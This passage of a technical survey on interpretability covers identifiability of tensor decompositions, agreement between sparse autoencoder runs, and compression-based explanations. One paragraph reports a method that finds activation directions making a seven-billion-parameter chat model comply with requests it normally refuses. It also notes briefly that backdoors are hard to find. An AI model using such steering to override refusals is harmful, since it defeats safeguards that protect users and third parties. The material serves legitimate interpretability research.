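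Ignoring this freedom can make comparisons between heads meaningless. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) discusses published work that compares singular vectors of different heads by cosine similarity in the heads' internal coordinates. Changing those coordinates changes the similarities, even though the model computes the same function. Comparing the subspaces that the heads read from the residual stream avoids this problem, because those subspaces do not depend on the internal coordinates.

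Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, uses the products themselves to predict what a head does. The quantity ρ measures how strongly position can affect a head's scores. It is the average, over a range of distances s, of

‖W_QR(s)W_Kᵀ − W_QW_Kᵀ‖² / ‖W_QW_Kᵀ‖².

Bento compared ρ with the behaviour of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it. In four language models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with lower ρ tended to be better at induction, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. In each model, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ.

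A head with a low ρ isn't necessarily an induction head, and a head with a high ρ may ignore position on actual text. The head's function also doesn't fully determine ρ, because adding the same number to all the scores for one query can change ρ without changing the attention pattern.

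## Whether unique factors are interpretable features

A unique decomposition supplies parts that do not depend on anyone's choice of basis, so it is tempting to conclude that these parts are the network's features. The argument takes three steps:

1. A layer's function determines its factors.
2. Those factors are the units with which the network computes.
3. The units survive small changes and retraining, and people can understand what each one does.

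The first step is the most certain, at least for almost all weights of a single layer with enough outputs. It is less certain for deep networks, since two quite different sets of real weights can compute the same function.

The second step is true in a narrow sense. A layer's output is exactly the sum of its terms, so deleting a term removes only that term's contribution. But the effect of that contribution depends on later layers and on which inputs occur. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of claim about a feature. Recovering the feature's direction is the third level. The fifth requires that changing the feature affects behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth requires that the explanation correctly predicts the effects of interventions it was not fitted to. A uniqueness theorem provides directions but no evidence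 about later layers.

The third step has the least mathematical support. The generic theorems hold with probability one for random weights, so an untrained layer also has unique factors, and nobody expects those factors to be meaningful. Uniqueness does not guarantee stability either, because a unique decomposition can have a very large condition number.

### The objection that uniqueness returns the neurons

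Suppose a square-activation layer has r neurons and its tensor has only one decomposition into r terms. The neurons already form such a decomposition, so any algorithm that finds it returns the neurons, which we could have read from the weights without tensor theory. If the decomposition is not unique, an algorithm may return terms that differ from the neurons, but the choice among decompositions is arbitrary again.

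This matters because neurons don't make good features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recall that researchers first hoped to use individual neurons as units of analysis, but found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

A small example shows why uniqueness does not help with such neurons. Let p measure whether a text contains a DNA sequence and q whether it contains a recipe, and suppose one neuron computes

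(p + q)² = p² + 2pq + q².

If no text contains both, pq is always zero, and the neuron's output on real texts is p² + q². A person would describe this as two detectors sharing a neuron. But the tensor also covers inputs that never occur, including those where p and q are both large and (p + q)² differs from p² + q². A unique decomposition therefore contains the mixed direction and not the two separate ones. The decomposition is correct for all possible inputs, but the interpretation depends on the inputs that actually occur.

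### Fewer terms than neurons

One reply is that the tensor's rank may be lower than the layer's width. Take three neurons that compute (x₁+x₂)², (x₁−x₂)² and x₁², with output weights (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The outputs, 2x₁² + 2x₂² and x₁², need only two terms: x₁² with output weights (2, 1), and x₂² with output weights (2, 0). This shorter decomposition is unique by Jennrich's theorem. Two of the original neurons mixed x₁ and x₂, but each new term depends on only one of them, so here the decomposition shows structure that was not visible in the individual neurons.

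However, this can only happen when the neurons are not unique. When Kruskal's condition holds, the neurons are the tensor's only decomposition of their size, and the tensor's rank equals the number of neurons. Almost all square-activation layers with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 neurons have rank 2,048. The reply therefore holds only if training produces exceptional weights.

A trained tensor may not have exactly low rank, but it could still be close to one that does. The digit classifiers of Pearce and colleagues and the three-layer classifier of house numbers were highly compressible, but those experiments used orthogonal directions and did not include a search for a CP decomposition with fewer terms.

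Approximation also brings back some of the ambiguity that uniqueness removed. Two low-rank tensors that each lie within 10% of the trained tensor can differ from each other by up to 20%, and unless the condition number is small, their terms may be quite different. If they are, we learn little about the trained layer from the fact that each low-rank tensor has a unique decomposition.

### Units that span several layers

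Another reply is to decompose several layers together. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out that a network's layers need not match intelligible units of computation. Sometimes several layers can be flattened into one, and some known circuits span multiple layers.

For example, suppose one layer has neurons (p+q)² and (p−q)², and the next layer uses only their difference, 4pq. Each neuron alone responds to either p or q, but their difference acts like an AND gate because it is zero unless both are present. If we study the first layer alone and treat its neurons as separate outputs, they are unique by Jennrich's theorem. If we include the next layer's weights, we only need to decompose the product 4pq. As with any bilinear neuron, the squares are then ambiguous, but the directions of the factors p and q are unique. This second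 description is more useful here because it leaves out a distinction between the neurons that doesn't affect the rest of the network.

This reply also works only for special weights, because in an identifiable deep architecture there are at most finitely many alternatives to the original neurons for almost every choice of weights. Whether tensor decompositions can improve on neurons therefore depends partly on how far trained weights are from generic ones, which is an empirical question.

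### Parameters, dictionaries and causes

The word "identifiable" can refer to three different problems. The tensor theorems are about recovering a network's parameters from its function. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover a dictionary of directions from recorded activations. The third problem is to recover the real properties that generated the data and so gave rise to those activations.

A network's function does not determine a sparse dictionary for its inputs. For example, a layer with outputs x₁² and x₂² has a unique decomposition into neurons. If every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the natural sparse dictionary contains those two directions. If every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1), it contains these instead, although the layer's function is the same. The function also does not determine what caused the inputs, because it specifies only the output for each input.

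Shi and colleagues draw a related distinction between choosing inputs and observing samples. One algorithm in their survey recovers overlapping directions from a sum of one-dimensional functions when it can evaluate the sum at any point. We can also evaluate a polynomial network at any point if we have its weights. An autoencoder receives only the activations that the data produce, so it needs assumptions about them.

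The usual assumption is sparsity. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem for activations that each combine at most k dictionary directions. The theorem requires the spark condition, meaning that two different combinations of at most k directions never give the same vector, or equivalently that the dictionary has Kruskal rank at least 2k. If two dictionaries meet this condition and both exactly reproduce a suitable collection of examples, they are the same up to order and scaling.

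The number of examples the theorem uses is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k directions from the dictionary. For 16 directions and k = 3, that is 940,800. For 4,096 directions and k = 40, it exceeds 10¹⁹⁰. The theorem shows that sparsity can make an overcomplete dictionary unique, but no real dataset has anywhere near 10¹⁹⁰ examples.

Even an exactly known dictionary may not reveal the causes of the activations. If two causes always occur together in the same proportion, their combined effect lies along one direction, and no method based on activations alone can separate them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore studies whether independent training runs agree, which researchers can measure without knowing the true concepts. Agreement is necessary for reliably finding the true concepts but not sufficient, because every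 run could make the same mistake.

### Do dictionaries of different sizes find the same units?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit splits into smaller ones. They tested sparse autoencoders against this standard. The hidden units of these autoencoders are called latents, and each has a direction in the dictionary.

To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Adding a latent usually improved the reconstruction if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent direction in the smaller autoencoder. The autoencoder with 1,536 latents had 657 such latents compared with the one with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Smaller autoencoders therefore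 miss some information rather than just describing it more coarsely.

To test whether the directions in a large dictionary could be broken into smaller parts, they trained a second autoencoder on all 49,152 of them. It had 2,304 latents, used about four of them for each direction, and explained 55% of the variance. The direction for "Einstein" split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. On a sample of 1,000 directions, a language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Shi and colleagues note that the test involved only reconstructing dictionary weights, with no check of activations or interventions, so it does not show that the network uses the parts.

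An exact tensor decomposition has an advantage over an autoencoder because the tensor's rank fixes the number of terms. With an autoencoder, the researcher chooses the dictionary size, and different sizes give different units. Approximate tensor decompositions have the same problem, because we have to choose the number of terms.

### Do training runs agree?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the latents of two runs to maximise average cosine similarity, once by input weights and once by output weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with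 a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Latents found in more runs tended to have better explanations, but many found in only one run were also easy to interpret, so being interpretable does not guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

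Song and colleagues reply that much better agreement is possible. They measure agreement by the average absolute cosine similarity of paired directions, rather than the share above a threshold. On synthetic data with 16 known features in eight dimensions, a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest latents for each input, scored 0.97 against the true directions, while a standard autoencoder scored 0.63. Between runs on Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents reached about 0.80.

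The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Song and colleagues used a different layer and half as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose had found higher agreement between smaller dictionaries. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Still, 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so the high average did not come from a small group of nearly identical latents. Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose found them more dependent on the seed than standard autoencoders.

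Agreement also depended on how often a latent was active. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. This is a problem for anyone searching for rare mechanisms, such as a backdoor.

Two runs can disagree even when both find the true features. In another synthetic test, the autoencoder had 160 latents for only 80 features. Its directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. With spare latents, each run could represent the same features in a different way. Surplus neurons make a polynomial network's parameters ambiguous for a similar reason.

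### A stable dictionary with unstable activations

Two runs could find the same dictionary and still use it differently. Take the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and allow two of them for each input. Then

(2, 1) = 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) = 1.5(1, 1) + 0.5(1, −1).

Two runs with identical dictionaries could have different active features, such as the first two in one run and the last two in the other. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen even when both runs reconstruct the data equally well.

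They tried three changes to the TopK autoencoder, adding them one after another. First, they allowed negative coefficients, so one direction could represent both a concept and its opposite. Next, they added a penalty that makes directions used together closer to perpendicular. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. They compared runs by the similarity of their directions and by the overlap of their active latents, defined as the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

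| Autoencoder | Directions, synthetic data | Active latents, synthetic data | Directions, Pythia-160M | Active latents, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also with the penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also with the five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full method was almost perfectly consistent on synthetic data with independent random directions, but on Pythia it did slightly worse than the ordinary TopK autoencoder. With 40 active latents per input, an overlap of 0.40 means two runs share about 23 of them, and 0.63 means they share about 31. On activations from the image model DINOv2, the version with the penalty but without the five-step encoder had the highest overlap, 0.59 compared with 0.52 for TopK.

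Greater consistency did not make the Pythia latents better at detecting concepts. When Nelson and colleagues tested how well a few latents could predict concepts chosen in advance, all four versions had an accuracy of about 0.91. This suggests that consistency and interpretability need separate tests.

A convincing description of when a latent is active is weak evidence that training found a meaningful direction. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which autoencoders with some weights kept at or near their random starting values scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

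### Stable subspaces, different latents

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence closer to tensor decompositions. Each latent in the autoencoder is a quadratic function xᵀWᵢx of an activation vector x, and the autoencoder reconstructs the products xᵢxⱼ instead of x. A quadratic latent can capture a shape that needs more than one direction. For example, it can compute the squared distance from the centre of a circle, which depends on two directions.

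They trained these autoencoders on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. In one version, a sparse set of weights combined squared directions into latents, and most latents needed five dimensions or fewer. Some had a recognisable meaning, such as one that responded to references to the United States and grouped the parts of "U.S." into small clusters. Without the sparsity constraint, most latents used nearly all the available dimensions, so the low-dimensional structure depended on that constraint.

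When autoencoders differed only in the strength of a penalty for dense activations, their individual latents agreed by only 15–50%, while the spaces that the latents spanned agreed by more than 90% at similar penalty strengths.

The rotation problem explains part of this difference. If we write each Wᵢ as a row of a matrix 𝒲, the reconstruction depends only on 𝒲ᵀ𝒲. Replacing 𝒲 by O𝒲, for any orthogonal matrix O, mixes the latents but leaves 𝒲ᵀ𝒲 unchanged. The reconstruction error therefore determines at most the space they span, while the penalty and any limits on the latents' form determine which latents are chosen within it. Since the compared runs used different penalties, we should expect their latents to differ more than their spaces. The experiment does not show how much the latents would vary between random seeds with the penalty fixed.

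### Many directions for one behaviour

Deep causal transcoding uses tensor decompositions to look for features in ordinary transformers. The method adds a vector θ to the activations at one layer and measures how the activations change several layers later. It then approximates this change by a sum of terms αᵢσ(vᵢ·θ)uᵢ, where vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ an output direction and αᵢ a strength.

If σ is linear, fitting the terms means factoring a matrix of first derivatives, so the directions are ambiguous unless we require them to be orthogonal. If σ squares its input, the terms give a CP decomposition of the tensor of second derivatives, which has the same form as the tensor of a square-activation layer. These directions can be unique even if they overlap. A version with an exponential σ uses derivatives of every order, but there is no known guarantee that it recovers the right directions.

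In a test on a chat model with seven billion parameters, each version was used to find directions that make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The exponential version worked best on new requests, followed by the quadratic version and then the linear ones. This fits the idea that useful directions overlap, although the versions also differ in other ways.

At least 240 of the 512 directions from one exponential fit produced the same general behaviour. Their average absolute cosine similarity was 0.36, so they were related but far from identical. Adding their average to the activations worked less well than adding the best single direction, which is evidence against all of them being noisy copies of one true feature. But removing the average direction from the model worked better than removing individual ones, which suggests that they share an important component. Even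 if all 240 directions were mathematically unique, a person might give them the same name.

### Whether compression favours understandable parts

Gauderis and colleagues give a reason to expect some decompositions to be easier to understand than others. They treat an explanation as a message and prefer the shortest one that describes the network accurately enough. One part of the message describes the components and their connections, and the other relates those components to concepts a person already has. Rewriting a network in a shorter form improves the explanation only if it shortens the first part by at least as much as it lengthens the second.

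The layer with three neurons and rank two fits this account well. Its neurons have 12 weights, while the shorter decomposition has eight, with one term that depends only on x₁ and another that depends only on x₂. If a tensor has a unique decomposition of minimal size, no shorter list of rank-one terms exists, though a different format might still give a shorter description.

Which units seem simplest also depends on how we measure simplicity. Leask and colleagues imagine objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and shape, or nine, one for each combination such as "blue square". The larger dictionary needs one active latent per object instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But if all combinations are equally common, specifying an object takes log₂9, or about 3.2 bits, with either dictionary. The smaller dictionary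 itself takes fewer bits to describe, so total description length favours the separate colours and shapes.

Compression can also favour the description that is harder to understand. In the example with DNA sequences and recipes, (p + q)² needs one neuron, while p² + q² needs two. Both give the same output on every text in the data, so they are equally accurate if accuracy is measured only on relevant inputs, as Gauderis and colleagues allow. The longer description is still the better explanation if two simple detectors are so much easier for a person to understand than one mixed detector that they justify the extra weights.

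Calculating that trade-off requires a measure of how hard each component is to understand. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that this difficulty depends on the person and that compression alone is not enough. They rely on a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. They also prove that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to components that are easier to interpret. This proof assumes a link between compression and understanding in the choice of code, so experiments with people, or with reliable substitutes for their judgement, would still have to show that a particular code has this property.
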